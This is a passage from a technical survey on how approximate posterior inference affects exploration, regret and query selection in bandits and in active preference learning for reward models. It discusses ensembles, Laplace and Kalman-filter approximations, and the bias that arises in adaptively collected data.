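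Suppose the approximation deletes the remaining 1 per cent and rescales the rest. At α = 0, the divergence is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01, at every step. The learner always chooses arm 2, so if arm 1 is better by 0.1, the regret grows by 0.1 per step for ever. The divergence is small only because the prior strongly favoured the wrong arm. If the prior odds had been even, the same deletion would have produced a divergence of 0.69.

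The first theorem describes over-exploration for any α above 0. The approximation divides the probability that arm 1 is better by a factor r slightly above 1, and moves the probability it removes to arm 2. At α = 1, the divergence is at most ln r. With an error limit of 0.01, the learner can therefore choose the worse arm in about 1 per cent of steps, even after the exact posterior has become practically certain. This is possible because the α = 1 divergence averages over the exact posterior, so errors where that posterior has almost no probability add very little to the divergence.

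Both theorems are worst-case results. They show that a small α-divergence does not guarantee low regret, but they do not show that any particular inference method performs this badly.

### What carries over to a learner that only wants information

A preference learner usually collects no reward while it asks questions, so regret is the wrong measure of its success, but it can still under-explore. In the earlier query, two reward models predict 0.9 and 0.1. If their exact posterior probabilities are now 99 per cent and 1 per cent, the information gain of 0.017 nats is correct. An approximation that drops the less likely model computes a gain of zero, so the learner asks other questions instead. If the dropped model is the right one, three answers in a row that fit it would have raised its odds to about 7 to 1 in its favour.

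The bound from the previous section limits how far an error in the posterior can understate a query's expected information gain. At the total variation distance here, 0.01, a yes/no query with an expected gain above 0.063 nats cannot appear to have none. Regret has no such bound, because the bandit can repeat the same mistake at every step. Even when the expected gain is small, the learner may keep the wrong reward model indefinitely for a user in the remaining 1 per cent.

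In Phan and colleagues' construction, the approximate posterior puts all its probability on arm 2 being better but can still leave the size of the gap uncertain. An information-seeking learner that chooses queries to estimate the gap would still try arm 1, while one that chooses them only to learn the ranking would have no reason to.

Over-exploration matters less when there is no reward to lose. Under Thompson sampling, 1 per cent of misplaced probability wastes about 1 per cent of the questions. A rule that always asks the top-scoring query can waste all of them if the approximation permanently overstates the uncertainty about one query, because that query can stay at the top. Dropout behaved similarly in the test by Foong and colleagues.

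Sublinear regret is also a weaker guarantee than a reward learner needs. A bandit algorithm has to find the best arm but can estimate the others poorly, whereas a reward model must often score many different options. The analysis also assumes that the exact posterior would be reliable, but a wrong model of the person can leave the learner stuck with a false reward model even when inference is exact.

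### Forced exploration

One remedy for under-exploration is forced exploration, which means asking some queries at random regardless of the posterior. Phan and colleagues analyse a version in which the learner picks an arm uniformly at random with probability p_t at step t, and otherwise follows the approximate posterior. In their third theorem, they prove that for α ≤ 0 this gives sublinear regret under any fixed error limit, however large, provided that the probabilities p_t shrink to zero but their sum grows without limit. The sequence 1/t meets both conditions, but 1/t² fails the second because its sum is only about 1.64, so the learner would make fewer than two random choices on average, however long it ran.

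The learner keeps trying every arm because the sum is infinite. Under standard conditions on the prior and the rewards, the exact posterior then concentrates on the best arm. The random choices take up a vanishing share of the steps because their probabilities shrink.

The limit on the divergence then forces the approximation Q to follow the exact posterior P. With α ≤ 0, the divergence would grow indefinitely if Q kept a fixed probability on an arm whose probability under P was falling to zero. But Q may follow slowly. With two arms, α = 0 and a divergence limit of 1, Q can still give the worse arm a probability of 22 per cent when P gives it 1 in 1,000. That maximum falls to just under 10 per cent when P gives the arm 1 in a million, and to about 4 per cent at 1 in a trillion. The theorem itself gives no rate of convergence.

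For α above 0, forced exploration cannot guarantee sublinear regret. With the approximation in the first theorem, the algorithm keeps choosing the worse arm at a constant rate no matter how certain the exact posterior becomes, so extra data does not help.

The simulation results are consistent with this division. Forced exploration lowered the regret of the narrow approximation in the two-armed example, but not of the wide one. It also helped mean-field inference and an ensemble of five models on a problem with 50 correlated arms. To locate the cause, Phan and colleagues separated the choice of actions from the updating of the posterior. The regret of the under-exploring methods fell significantly when exact Thompson sampling handled the updating, but it was about as high as with the approximation alone when those methods handled the updating and exact sampling chose the actions. They conclude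 that these methods do not explore enough for the posterior to settle on the right arm.

The number of random queries depends on the schedule. With p_t = 1/t, a learner makes about 5 random choices in 100 steps and fewer than 10 in 3,000. For the 50-armed problem, the researchers used 50/t, which gives about 254 random choices in 3,000 steps, or about 5 per arm.

Preference learning has far more possible queries. In a session of 60 questions, the 1/t schedule produces about 4.7 random ones. If 5 per cent of the pool would expose the error, the chance of asking at least one of those queries at random is about 21 per cent. If only one of the 499,500 pairs in the earlier robot example would expose it, about 346,000 random draws would be needed for an even chance of finding that pair. A guarantee that relies on trying every arm infinitely often therefore gives little assurance in sessions this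 short, although the answer to a random query can also inform the model about similar pairs.

### Conditions that make random choices unnecessary

In *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems*, Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022) credit the sublinear regret mostly to the random choices and look for an algorithm that doesn't need them. They limit the KL divergence in both directions, since a limit in one direction is not enough. Together, the two limits rule out both deleting plausible possibilities and keeping implausible ones. Their algorithm ranks each arm by a high quantile of its approximate posterior, so uncertainty raises an arm's rank. For rewards of 0 or 1, its regret grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of steps.

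Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, extended this approach to Thompson sampling when the average reward is a linear function of d features. With exact inference, the regret is at most of order d^(3/2)√T, apart from logarithmic factors. The same rate holds with approximate inference if two α-divergences, one with α above 1 and one with α below 0, stay under any fixed finite limit, but the constants get worse. With Gaussian sampling, α = 2 and a limit of 1, one factor in the bound rises from about 26 to about 478.

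A Gaussian posterior that is always too narrow by the same factor meets this condition for a suitable choice of α, which fits the earlier finding that a fixed scale error delays learning but doesn't stop it. The mean-field posterior in the speed-and-caution example fails the condition. Its KL divergence from the exact posterior grows from 0.83 to 2.37 nats over the 95 questions about the difference, and would keep growing without a fixed limit if the learner went on, because the learner's choices make its approximation worse.

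In Huang and colleagues' 2024 experiments, an approximation that dropped correlations performed about as well as the exact method. However, they drew the features of the available arms independently at random, so there were probably few strong correlations to drop. A learner creates strong correlations when it repeatedly queries the same trade-off.

### How large does an ensemble have to be?

Ensemble sampling replaces the posterior with a set of fitted models and, at each step, acts on one picked at random. *Ensemble Sampling* (2017) bounds its regret by that of Thompson sampling plus an error term that grows linearly with the number of steps. Phan and colleagues restate the bound for separate arms. With 10 arms and 1,000 steps, keeping the extra regret below a fifth of the largest possible loss requires about 33,600 models if the two error terms get equal shares of that allowance. Phan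 and colleagues also show that forced exploration restores sublinear regret with a number of models that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

Later work reduced the ensemble size required for linear bandits. *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022) presents its bound as the first rigorously proved one. To match Thompson sampling, the bound needs about KT/d models, where K is the number of actions, T the number of steps and d the number of features. For 10 actions, 10 features and 1,000 steps, that is 1,000 models. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) reduced the size to order d log T, with regret of order d^(5/2)√T. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (2026) kept that size and matched the d^(3/2)√T rate of Thompson sampling. *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (2026) reduced the size further, to roughly d log d + d log log T, and cites problems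 on which an ensemble of size proportional to d has regret that grows linearly with T.

Reward learners often use five models, far fewer than these results require for a model with hundreds of weights. Five linear models can disagree along at most four independent directions, so with 200 weights they agree exactly in at least 196. Few queries lie entirely in those directions, but many lie close to them. Even if the five models are independent draws from an exact Gaussian posterior, the variance of their predictions is less than a fifth of the true value for about 6 per cent of queries. If the learner keeps updating the same five models, it may keep underrating those queries.

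### When one approximation becomes the next prior

In their analysis, Phan and colleagues compute each approximation afresh from the exact posterior, so an error at one step does not carry over to the next. Many practical systems instead use the current approximate posterior as the prior for the next answer. This is quick because the system does not have to reprocess old answers, but each approximation builds on the errors of the one before.

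In the example with one reward weight, suppose the approximation understates the variance by only 10 per cent. A learner that refits on all its answers makes this error once, so its variance after n answers is 0.9/(n + 1). A learner that updates sequentially makes the error after every answer, so each answer changes its variance from v to 0.9 × v/(1 + v).

| Method | Answers before it stops | Standard deviation it computes | Actual standard deviation |
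|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 49 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 10% too small, refitted on all answers | 44 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 10% too small, updated sequentially | 17 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Removing the stopping rule would not fix the sequential learner. Its variance shrinks so fast that later answers hardly move the estimate, which settles at a value that may not be the true weight. If each update instead overstated the variance by 10 per cent, the computed variance would never fall below 0.1. Every query would then appear to provide at least 0.048 nats of information, so the learner would never stop.

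Deletions are also harder to undo. Once a sequential learner gives a reward model zero probability, updating by Bayes' rule keeps it at zero. A learner that refits can bring the model back if the answers it has received happen to contain evidence for it.

Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues (2020) compared the two ways of updating on pairwise preferences in *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing*. Both versions of their system choose pairs by expected information gain and approximate the posterior with independent Gaussians. One refits to all the answers, while the other uses the last posterior as the prior and updates only the scores of the two options just compared. The researchers calculated the final scores the same way for every method, so any difference in accuracy came from the choice of pairs.

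In simulations with 20 options, refitting gave the most accurate scores by a substantial margin, whether the true scores were close together or far apart. It also did best on real comparisons of images and videos. To reach the same accuracy with 20 options, the refitting version needed 40 minutes of a person's time, while Hybrid-MST needed 120. Hybrid-MST is an earlier method that saves computation by calculating the gain only within the compared pair, and other differences between the methods also contribute to the gap in time. The comparison between the refitting and sequential versions doesn't isolate accumulated error either, because the sequential version also ignores what an answer implies about the other options.

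Refitting takes more computation, and on an ordinary processor it was the slowest method timed. It also cannot fix an error that the approximation repeats with every refit. In the speed-and-caution example, mean-field inference keeps only the diagonal of the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix). Each answer adds a fixed amount to that diagonal, so the variances are the same whether the learner refits or updates sequentially, and the learner still never asks about the sum.

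## How good are the uncertainty estimates of reward models built on language models?

The networks in the earlier comparisons were small enough that a slow sampling method could compute a reference posterior. A reward model with hundreds of millions of weights is far too large for that, so researchers test its uncertainty estimates in other ways. They check whether the estimates are highest where the model's predictions are worst, or they use the estimates to select queries and check whether the resulting reward model is better. A failure on the second test is harder to interpret, because the selection rule can be at fault even when the estimates are good.

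### An early test on summaries

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried active selection on people's comparisons of machine-written summaries. They trained an ensemble of reward models. For each member, they took a language model with 417 million parameters, replaced its last layer with a randomly initialized one that outputs a score, and fine-tuned the whole network on the comparisons. Each member had a different initial last layer and trained on its own random half of the comparisons.

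The pool held 92,858 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, all of which labellers had already answered. For each query, the system drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the answer to the one its selection rule ranked highest, until it had 4,096 answers. Gleave and Irving tried three rules:

- Uncertainty sampling picks the pair whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5.
- The variance rule picks the pair on which the members' probabilities vary most.
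- Their version of Thompson sampling picks a member at random and takes the comparison to which that member gives the highest reward.

Over five training runs with different random seeds, no rule did significantly better than random choice. The Thompson rule selects for high scores rather than disagreement, so its failure is only weak evidence about the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

The test could also have missed a modest benefit. The same model, trained on all 92,858 comparisons, matched the labellers' choices 61.8 per cent of the time, give or take 3 points. That is only about 12 points better than guessing, and random selection had already achieved part of that gain, which left less room for the selection rules to show an improvement.

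### Checking uncertainty against known errors

To examine the uncertainty estimates, Gleave and Irving replaced the labellers with an oracle, a reward model trained on the full set of human answers. They sampled each new answer from the oracle's predicted probabilities, so they knew the true probability for every pair. They then trained an ensemble on some of these answers and measured its error on each pair by the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's.

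The rank correlation between this error and the variance across members was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, the highest value in any test. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two put the pairs in the same order. Gleave and Irving conclude that the estimates are better than random but poor, since they explain at most 13 per cent of the variation in error.

To estimate roughly how this affects selection, suppose that uncertainty and error are jointly Gaussian after suitable rescaling. At a rank correlation of 0.36, the most uncertain of 16 random pairs would have an error 0.66 standard deviations above the average. If uncertainty matched error perfectly, the figure would be 1.77.

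However, even an exact posterior would not give a correlation of 1 between variance and squared error. The variance is the average squared error over all the reward models that remain plausible, but each pair has only one actual error, which may be small even when the variance is large. If the posterior for every score gap were an exact Gaussian, and the variances followed a lognormal distribution with about two thirds of them within a factor of 2.7 of the median, the rank correlation would be only about 0.45. The oracle test shows that the signal is weak, but not how much of the weakness comes from inference error.

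Even thousands of ensemble members may not be enough, although Gleave and Irving extrapolate from the trend with ensemble size that they might be. Every member comes from the same random training procedure, so adding members gives a more precise estimate of the spread that procedure produces but doesn't change the spread. For roughly Gaussian predictions, the standard error of the estimated variance is 100 per cent with 3 members and 22 per cent with 42, so further members would remove little noise.

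### Why calibrated answers are not enough

The same reward models gave well-calibrated answer probabilities. When a calibrated model gives one summary a 70 per cent chance of winning, people prefer that summary about 70 per cent of the time. But this is an average over all pairs with the same prediction, and the true probability can vary widely between those pairs.

Suppose a model predicts, for every pair of summaries in two groups, that people will choose the favoured summary with probability 0.7. In the uniform group, people choose it 70 per cent of the time for every pair. In the mixed group, they choose it 90 per cent of the time for half the pairs and 50 per cent for the other half, and the model cannot tell which half a pair belongs to. Its predictions are perfectly calibrated in both groups, because the mixed group also averages 70 per cent.

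A posterior that represented both possibilities would give each query in the mixed group an expected information gain of 0.102 nats and each query in the uniform group a gain of zero. An ensemble whose members all predict 0.7 would pass any calibration test, but it gives a gain of zero for both groups because it represents none of the epistemic uncertainty.

### Spending queries on pairs that people cannot tell apart

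Uncertainty sampling makes the opposite mistake, because it counts all uncertainty, including the kind that a label can't reduce. If every ensemble member predicts 0.5 for one pair, while half predict 0.9 and half predict 0.5 for another, it chooses the first pair because the average prediction is 0.5 rather than 0.7. But the members agree on the first pair, so the information gain from labeling it is zero.

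Such pairs can take up most of the queries even if they are uncommon. Suppose that one pair in ten is a known coin flip and that no other pair has an average prediction as close to 0.5. A random draw of 16 pairs includes at least one coin flip 81 per cent of the time, so 81 per cent of the rule's queries provide no information.

Gleave and Irving suspect that this happened in their experiment, because the randomness of the answers varied widely between pairs and was often large enough to hide the epistemic uncertainty. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, report that labellers typically agree on only 60 to 75 per cent of such comparisons. They also tested a selection rule that combines uncertainty with a measure of prompt diversity, and it did much better with epistemic uncertainty than with total uncertainty.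 But confusing the two kinds of uncertainty cannot fully explain Gleave and Irving's result, because the variance rule ignores pairs on which the ensemble members agree, and it failed too.

### Errors that ensemble members share

Gleave and Irving suspect that the uncertainty estimates are poor mainly because the ensemble's members are too similar. All the members start from the same pretrained model, and fine-tuning works well with few answers because it keeps them close to that model. Most earlier successes with ensembles used networks trained from scratch.

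The problem is easiest to see if each member's error in a score gap has two parts:

error of member k = s + d_k

The error of ensemble member k is s + d_k, where s is the error that all members inherit from the pretrained model and d_k is the member's own deviation. The variance across members measures only the variance of d_k. If s has a variance of 0.9 across similar pairs and d_k has a variance of 0.1, the variance across members is a tenth of a single member's error variance, however many members the ensemble has.

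If the ratio were the same for every pair, this would be an error of scale and might leave the queries in mostly the same order. But the pretrained model probably represents some subjects better than others. Where it represents a subject badly, s is large but the members may still agree, in which case the learner avoids the queries it most needs.

Gleave and Irving present this as a conjecture. They did not fine-tune an ensemble from several separately pretrained models, which would have tested it. They also considered other explanations for the failure of active selection:

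- **The selection rule.** They think it unlikely that the rule alone was at fault, because Christiano and colleagues had some success with a similar one. But the variance rule is not the same as expected information gain. Two members that predict 0.55 and 0.45 have the same variance as two that predict 0.99 and 0.89, although the information gain is about five times higher in the latter case.
- **The data.** If all the comparisons are about equally informative, no rule can do much better than random choice. Judging summaries is a narrow task, so this is plausible.
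- **The fixed pool.** Newly generated pairs of summaries might have been more informative than any in the data set.

The low correlation in the oracle test is evidence that the estimates were poor, but the other causes may also have contributed. Gleave and Irving suggest estimating the most any selection rule could gain, by repeatedly adding the comparison that most improves accuracy on held-out data.

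### Redundant queries in a batch

Melo and colleagues propose two reasons why Bayesian selection fails with language models. One is that approximate inference is biased. The other is that retraining a large model after every answer takes too much computation, so systems select queries in batches, using rules designed to pick one at a time.

A selection rule that values a batch by adding up the expected gains of its queries can overvalue the batch even when the posterior is exact. Take the earlier model with graded answers, a noise variance of 1 and a variance of 1 for the score gap. A single query has an expected gain of 0.347 nats. If the pool contains 320 copies of that query, the rule values a batch of all 320 at 111 nats, but the expected gain from their answers together is 2.9 nats.

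The Reddit pool invites this kind of repetition, because its 92,000 or so comparisons involve only about 14,000 distinct prompts. When Melo and colleagues selected batches of 320 by expected information gain, only about 70 per cent of the prompts in a batch were distinct. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term for diversity:

score = expected information gain + β × entropy of the selected prompts

The entropy term uses the language model's internal representation of each prompt and needs no preference answers. It is high for a prompt that lies in a sparse region and has few selected neighbours. The first selected neighbour lowers the entropy score by 1, the next by 1/2 and the next by 1/3. With the published β of 0.01, the first selected neighbour cancels 0.01 nats of estimated information gain. The system updates the neighbour counts after each choice but keeps the information gains fixed until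 the batch is complete.

Melo and colleagues evaluated the uncertainty estimates only indirectly, by how much probability the trained model assigned to held-out human answers. On the Reddit data, choosing queries by expected information gain alone did no better than random selection, whether the language model had 7, 70 or 140 billion parameters. BAL-PM matched random selection with about a third fewer answers. Removing its uncertainty term made it worse, which suggests that the ensemble's estimates contained some useful information.

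These results support the redundancy explanation but do not test the claim about biased inference, because the experiments never compare the estimated uncertainty with actual errors. Redundancy explains less of Gleave and Irving's result, because their system chose each query from only 16 random candidates, which limits repetition, whereas a batch of the top 320 comes from the most uncertain 0.35 per cent of the pool. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the diversity term can favour nonsensical prompts if they are scattered across the language model's representation space.

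### Four methods compared directly

Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, tested uncertainty estimates without any active selection. They compared four methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks, called heads, on top of one frozen language model, whose own weights do not change
- an ensemble of 8 sets of low-rank adapters, small trainable additions to the model's layers
- Monte Carlo dropout before the last layer of a fine-tuned model, with 20 random draws
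- a single linear head on a frozen model, with a Laplace approximation for its weights

Yang and colleagues trained these reward models on three preference data sets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on a separate benchmark. Each method gives every reply a reward and an interval around it. They call a prediction confident if the intervals of the two replies do not overlap.

The linear head scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on one of the training sets. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered most. Both methods with a frozen model improved considerably when that model had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. With a generic language model, they did worse than the adapters and dropout.

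Calibration was similar across methods. With generic starting models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average, and the error for the upper and lower bounds was below 0.01. The bound error is easy to keep low, because it counts only frequencies that fall outside the bounds, and bounds of 0 and 1 would have no error. Calibration was also a condition for choosing each method's settings. With the largest generic model, at 32 billion parameters, the bound error of the ensemble of heads rose sharply.

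To rank the methods, Yang and colleagues combined accuracy and confidence in one score. If w is the share of correct predictions, CT the share that are confident and correct, and CF the share that are confident and wrong, then

score = CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

The score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones, but it also depends heavily on accuracy, as these hypothetical models show.

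| Correct predictions | Confident when correct | Confident when wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 50% | 0.44 |
| 80% | 75% | 75% | 0.30 |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 0.62 |

Only the model in the top row has confidence that distinguishes correct predictions from wrong ones. The model in the bottom row expresses no uncertainty, yet it gets the best score because it is more accurate. Part of the starting model's large effect on the score may therefore come from better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates. Yang and colleagues found that using a starting model trained on preferences raised both accuracy and the share of predictions that were confident and correct.

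Another limitation of the intervals for preference queries is that they describe each reply separately. Suppose one ensemble member scores two replies 3 and 2, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both members predict the same preference probability, so the expected information gain is zero. But each reply's score has a standard deviation of 1.41 across the members, so the intervals overlap and the prediction counts as unconfident. The Bradley–Terry formula ignores such differences in level. Yang and colleagues limit them by adding a training penalty that keeps each pair's scores centred on zero.

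The linear head involves a further approximation. An exact Laplace approximation weights each answer by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, because an answer that the model could already predict gives little information about the head's parameters. Yang and colleagues follow Das and colleagues in giving every answer a weight of 1, which reduces the computation per update. An answer with p = 0.5 should have a weight of 0.25, so it counts four times too much, and one with p = 0.9 counts 11 times too much. Where the data dominate the prior, the variance is at most a quarter of the Laplace value. It is most understated in directions that the learner knows mainly from comparisons with predictable answers, so the posterior has the wrong shape as well as the wrong scale.

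### What heads on a frozen model can represent

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used an ensemble of heads on a frozen model to choose which replies to compare. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote candidate replies, a selection rule picked two, and another language model judged them. Melikidze and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates only indirectly, by training a new reward model on the resulting data and measuring its accuracy.

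One of their rules, InfoMax, picks the pair with the widest gap between the upper and lower bounds on the preference probability. The resulting reward model improved on its starting score by 0.297, compared with 0.278 for random pairs. The difference of 0.019 is just short of the 0.02 they consider significant. When they used the same data to fine-tune a language model directly, InfoMax did clearly worse than random pairs, improving by an average of 0.016 compared with 0.046.

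Melikidze and colleagues attribute the weak results to the objective. Their own rules favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality and did better on both tests, perhaps because such pairs give a clearer training signal. Poor uncertainty estimates could also have contributed, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes. InfoMax also does not measure expected information gain, because it builds its bounds from separate intervals for the two replies. In the example with scores of 3 and 2 or 1 and 0, if the intervals extended one standard deviation either way, InfoMax would give the pair 0.84 out of a possible 1.

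The architecture also limits what uncertainty the ensemble can represent. The frozen model turns each prompt and reply into a list of numbers, and every head receives only that list. The heads can therefore disagree about how much each feature in the list matters to people, but not about a feature that is missing from it.

Suppose that people prefer factually correct replies, but the frozen model gives the same list of numbers to a correct reply and a subtly wrong one. Every head scores the two replies equally and predicts a 0.5 probability that people prefer the correct one. The learner therefore treats the pair as a coin flip and expects no information gain from asking about it, although people may answer the same way every time. If it asks anyway, no answer can change the prediction. Neither more heads nor exact inference over their weights would help, because the model is misspecified.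 In practice, the two lists would differ slightly, and the heads would need many answers to learn the difference.

This limit helps explain why the frozen methods in Yang and colleagues' comparison depended so much on the starting model. Training the model on preferences before freezing it can bring out the features that people care about. Fine-tuning inside the active learning loop could do the same, but the ensemble members can then share errors, as Gleave and Irving suspected.

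### Filtering in a few directions

Unlike heads on a frozen model, the 200-direction method of Zhou and Biyik, called PreferenceEKF, can change weights throughout the network. It writes the full list of weights as

θ = Az + θ*

where θ* is the starting point, A is the fixed matrix of directions and z is a short list of coordinates. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, updates the posterior over z.

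The filter treats an answer of 0 or 1 as a measurement of the predicted probability p with Gaussian noise, and approximates p as a linear function of z. An expected answer and a surprising one therefore move the mean differently but shrink the variance by the same amount. The user sets the noise variance in advance. If it is 0.25, the correct value for p = 0.5, an answer with p = 0.9 gets only 36 per cent of the weight it should. This makes the filter underconfident after lopsided comparisons, whereas the unweighted linear head is overconfident. The filter can also add a little variance before each update, which could offset the overconfidence that builds up over sequential updates.

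Zhou and Biyik report that the filter was calibrated at least as well as the four methods they compared it with. Calibration tests the predictions directly, but good calibration does not show that a method has separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They also tested the filter on simulated control tasks with small networks, not on language models. The covariance table for 200 directions has only 40,000 entries, but the matrix A needs 200 numbers for every weight in the network, or 1.4 trillion for a language model with seven billion weights. A practical version for such a model would probably have to restrict the filter to adapters or a head.

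The posterior has no variance outside the chosen directions. If a person's preferences depend on a change to the weights outside those directions, the filter's variance over its coordinates can shrink toward zero while its predictions are still wrong.

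## Is a dataset biased because its questions were chosen?

An active learner collects an unrepresentative set of questions by design. Bayesian and frequentist statisticians have disagreed on whether this biases what it learns, largely because they estimate different things. A Bayesian asks which reward models are plausible given the answers received, while a frequentist asks how an estimate would behave on average if someone repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of questions, many times with the same person.

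### Why the choice of query cancels in Bayes' rule

Let θ be a reward model, x_t the query at step t and y_t the answer. Suppose the selection rule picks x_t with probability q(x_t | past), where "past" means the earlier queries and answers. The probability of the whole record under θ is the product of all the selection probabilities and all the answer probabilities, so

p(θ | record) ∝ p(θ) × ∏ q(x_t | past) × p(y_t | x_t, θ)

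p(θ | record) ∝ p(θ) × ∏ p(y_t | x_t, θ)

The second line follows because q does not contain θ. The selection probabilities multiply the probability of every reward model by the same number, which cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities. The posterior is therefore the same as it would be if the list of questions had been fixed in advance. The probability of stopping also cancels if the decision to stop depends only on past questions and answers.

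MacKay (1992) dismissed the worry about bias on similar grounds in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*. He appealed to the likelihood principle, which holds that, given the statistical model, the likelihood (the product of the answer probabilities) contains all the information in the data about θ.

The argument holds however poor the selection rule is. A learner can choose its questions with a very poor approximate posterior, and an exact posterior computed afterwards from the same answers will still be correct. In the speed-and-caution example, the mean-field learner never asked about the sum of the two weights, so an exact posterior computed from the answers it received would correctly show that the sum is as uncertain as it was at the start.

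Such a dataset is unbiased in the Bayesian sense but of little use to anyone who needs the sum. In *Sample reusability in importance-weighted active learning*, van Tulder (2012) makes the related point that every active learning strategy must undersample some regions, so a classifier that depends on examples from those regions will learn more from a random sample.

The cancellation holds under three conditions. First, the learner must compute the final posterior exactly, because the derivation does not cover approximations to it.

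Second, the model must be correctly specified. Otherwise the posterior favours whichever reward models best predict the answers to the questions asked, and a different mix of questions may favour different reward models. MacKay writes in his abstract that assuming a correct hypothesis space may prove to be the main weakness of his selection criteria.

Third, the selection must not use anything else that is related to the answer. Suppose an engineer who knows the user well chooses comparisons that she expects to surprise the learner. Her choices then carry information about θ, so q depends on θ and no longer cancels.

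### When people skip comparisons

The third condition can also fail without an engineer interfering. People skip or refuse some of the comparisons that the selection rule picks, so their decisions also affect which answers enter the data.

*SEL-BALD* (Gao, Yin and Saar-Tsechansky, 2024) studies active learning when a human expert can decline to label an item. It assumes that the expert labels item x with probability e(x), which depends on the item's recorded features but not on its hidden label. A labelled item then contributes e(x) × p(y | x, θ) to the probability of the record, and a refusal contributes 1 − e(x). If e is independent of θ, e(x) and 1 − e(x) cancel as q did.

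Refusals of this kind waste questions but do not bias the posterior. If the refusal rate is the same for every item, queries rank as they do in ordinary active learning. If it varies, a query's expected information gain is its usual value times e(x), the probability that the person answers. For example, if the person answers a 0.37-nat comparison only one time in ten, its expected gain is 0.037 nats, which is less than that of a 0.11-nat comparison they always answer.

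The assumption about hidden labels is strong. As Gao and colleagues note, an insurance agent may decline to investigate a claim because the location is remote, or because they already believe the claim is unlikely to be fraudulent. A remote location is harmless if the records include it. But if the agent's belief rests on evidence missing from the records, the decision not to investigate depends on the hidden label and the cancellation fails.

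The same can happen with preferences. Suppose that someone prefers option A to option B half the time, but is embarrassed to choose A and skips half of the comparisons in which they would have picked it. Out of 100 comparisons, the learner receives about 25 answers for A, 50 for B and 25 skips. If it discards the skips, it will estimate that A wins a third of the time, and more answers will narrow its posterior around that wrong figure.

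A learner that knew both skip rates could correct for them, but it could not estimate them by repeating the comparison alone. There are three unknowns (the preference and the two skip rates), and the shares of A answers, B answers and skips give only two independent numbers because they add up to 1.

Skipping does less harm when it depends on how close the options are. Suppose a person skips 60 per cent of near-ties and 10 per cent of clear choices, whichever option they would have picked. The answers they give still follow the model, so discarding the skips does not distort them. But a learner that ignores skips loses evidence, because each skip makes the odds of a near-tie six times higher.

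### Why averages are biased even when every answer is honest

In this example, an option wins each comparison with probability 0.5. The learner compares it once, then a second time only if it won the first. The table lists every possible outcome, and the last column gives the posterior mean of the win probability p under a uniform prior.

| Answers | Probability | Observed win rate | Posterior mean |
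|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Win, loss | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Win, win | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

The expected observed win rate is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375, although the true rate is 0.5 and every answer is honest. The observed rate is too low because a first win leads to a second comparison, which tends to pull the rate back down, while a first loss leads to no further comparison that could raise it.

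Pooling the answers from many such options removes the bias. Each option averages 0.75 wins in 1.5 comparisons, which gives the correct rate of 0.5. The bias arises from weighting every option's win rate equally, regardless of how many comparisons it is based on.

The rule for repeating the comparison does not affect the posterior. The posterior density is proportional to p^wins × (1 − p)^losses, and the rule contributes only a factor of 1 at each step, because it always continues after a win and always stops after a loss. After a win and then a loss, the density is 6p(1 − p), the same as for someone who had planned two comparisons.

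Yet the posterior mean is also biased in the frequentist sense. With p fixed at 0.5, its average over the three outcomes is 0.479. But if options come from a population whose true win probabilities follow the prior, the posterior mean equals the average true win probability among options with the same observed results. For example, if the true win probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those of the options that lose their first comparison average exactly one third. The posterior mean for these options is also one third, while their observed win rate is 0.

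Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove a general version of the frequentist result. Their theorem covers selection rules with two properties:

- **Exploit:** if the rule would pick an option, it would also pick it had the option's average so far been higher, with everything else unchanged.
- **Independence of irrelevant options:** when the rule does not pick an option, that option's past results have no influence on which of the others it picks.

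Under these conditions, the expected sample average of every option is at or below its true average after any number of rounds. The two can be equal only if the number of times the rule samples an option does not depend on that option's own results. With just two options, the first property is enough. Thompson sampling and several other standard bandit algorithms meet the conditions.

The size of the bias depends on how often an option's own results decide whether the learner samples it again. Nie and colleagues work this out for two options that succeed with probabilities μ₁ and μ₂. The learner tries each option once, then tries the one that did better again, choosing option 1 if they tie. The bias in option 1's average is

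−½ μ₁(1 − μ₁) μ₂

If option 2 fails, option 1 gets the next trial whatever its own result was, so no bias arises. If option 2 succeeds, option 1 gets another trial only if it also succeeded, which is the rule in the example above. When both options have a 0.5 probability of success, the bias is −0.0625. If option 2 always succeeds, the bias is −0.125, as in the table.

Nie and colleagues also simulated five options over 100 rounds, 10,000 times. Under Thompson sampling, at least three of the five averages were too low in 67 per cent of the runs, whereas a fixed schedule would have given 50 per cent. This downward bias coexists with the winner's curse, in which the option that looks best tends to have an inflated average. The winner's curse concerns whichever option comes out on top in a particular run, while the theorem concerns one named option across all the runs, including those in which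 it started badly and the learner dropped it.

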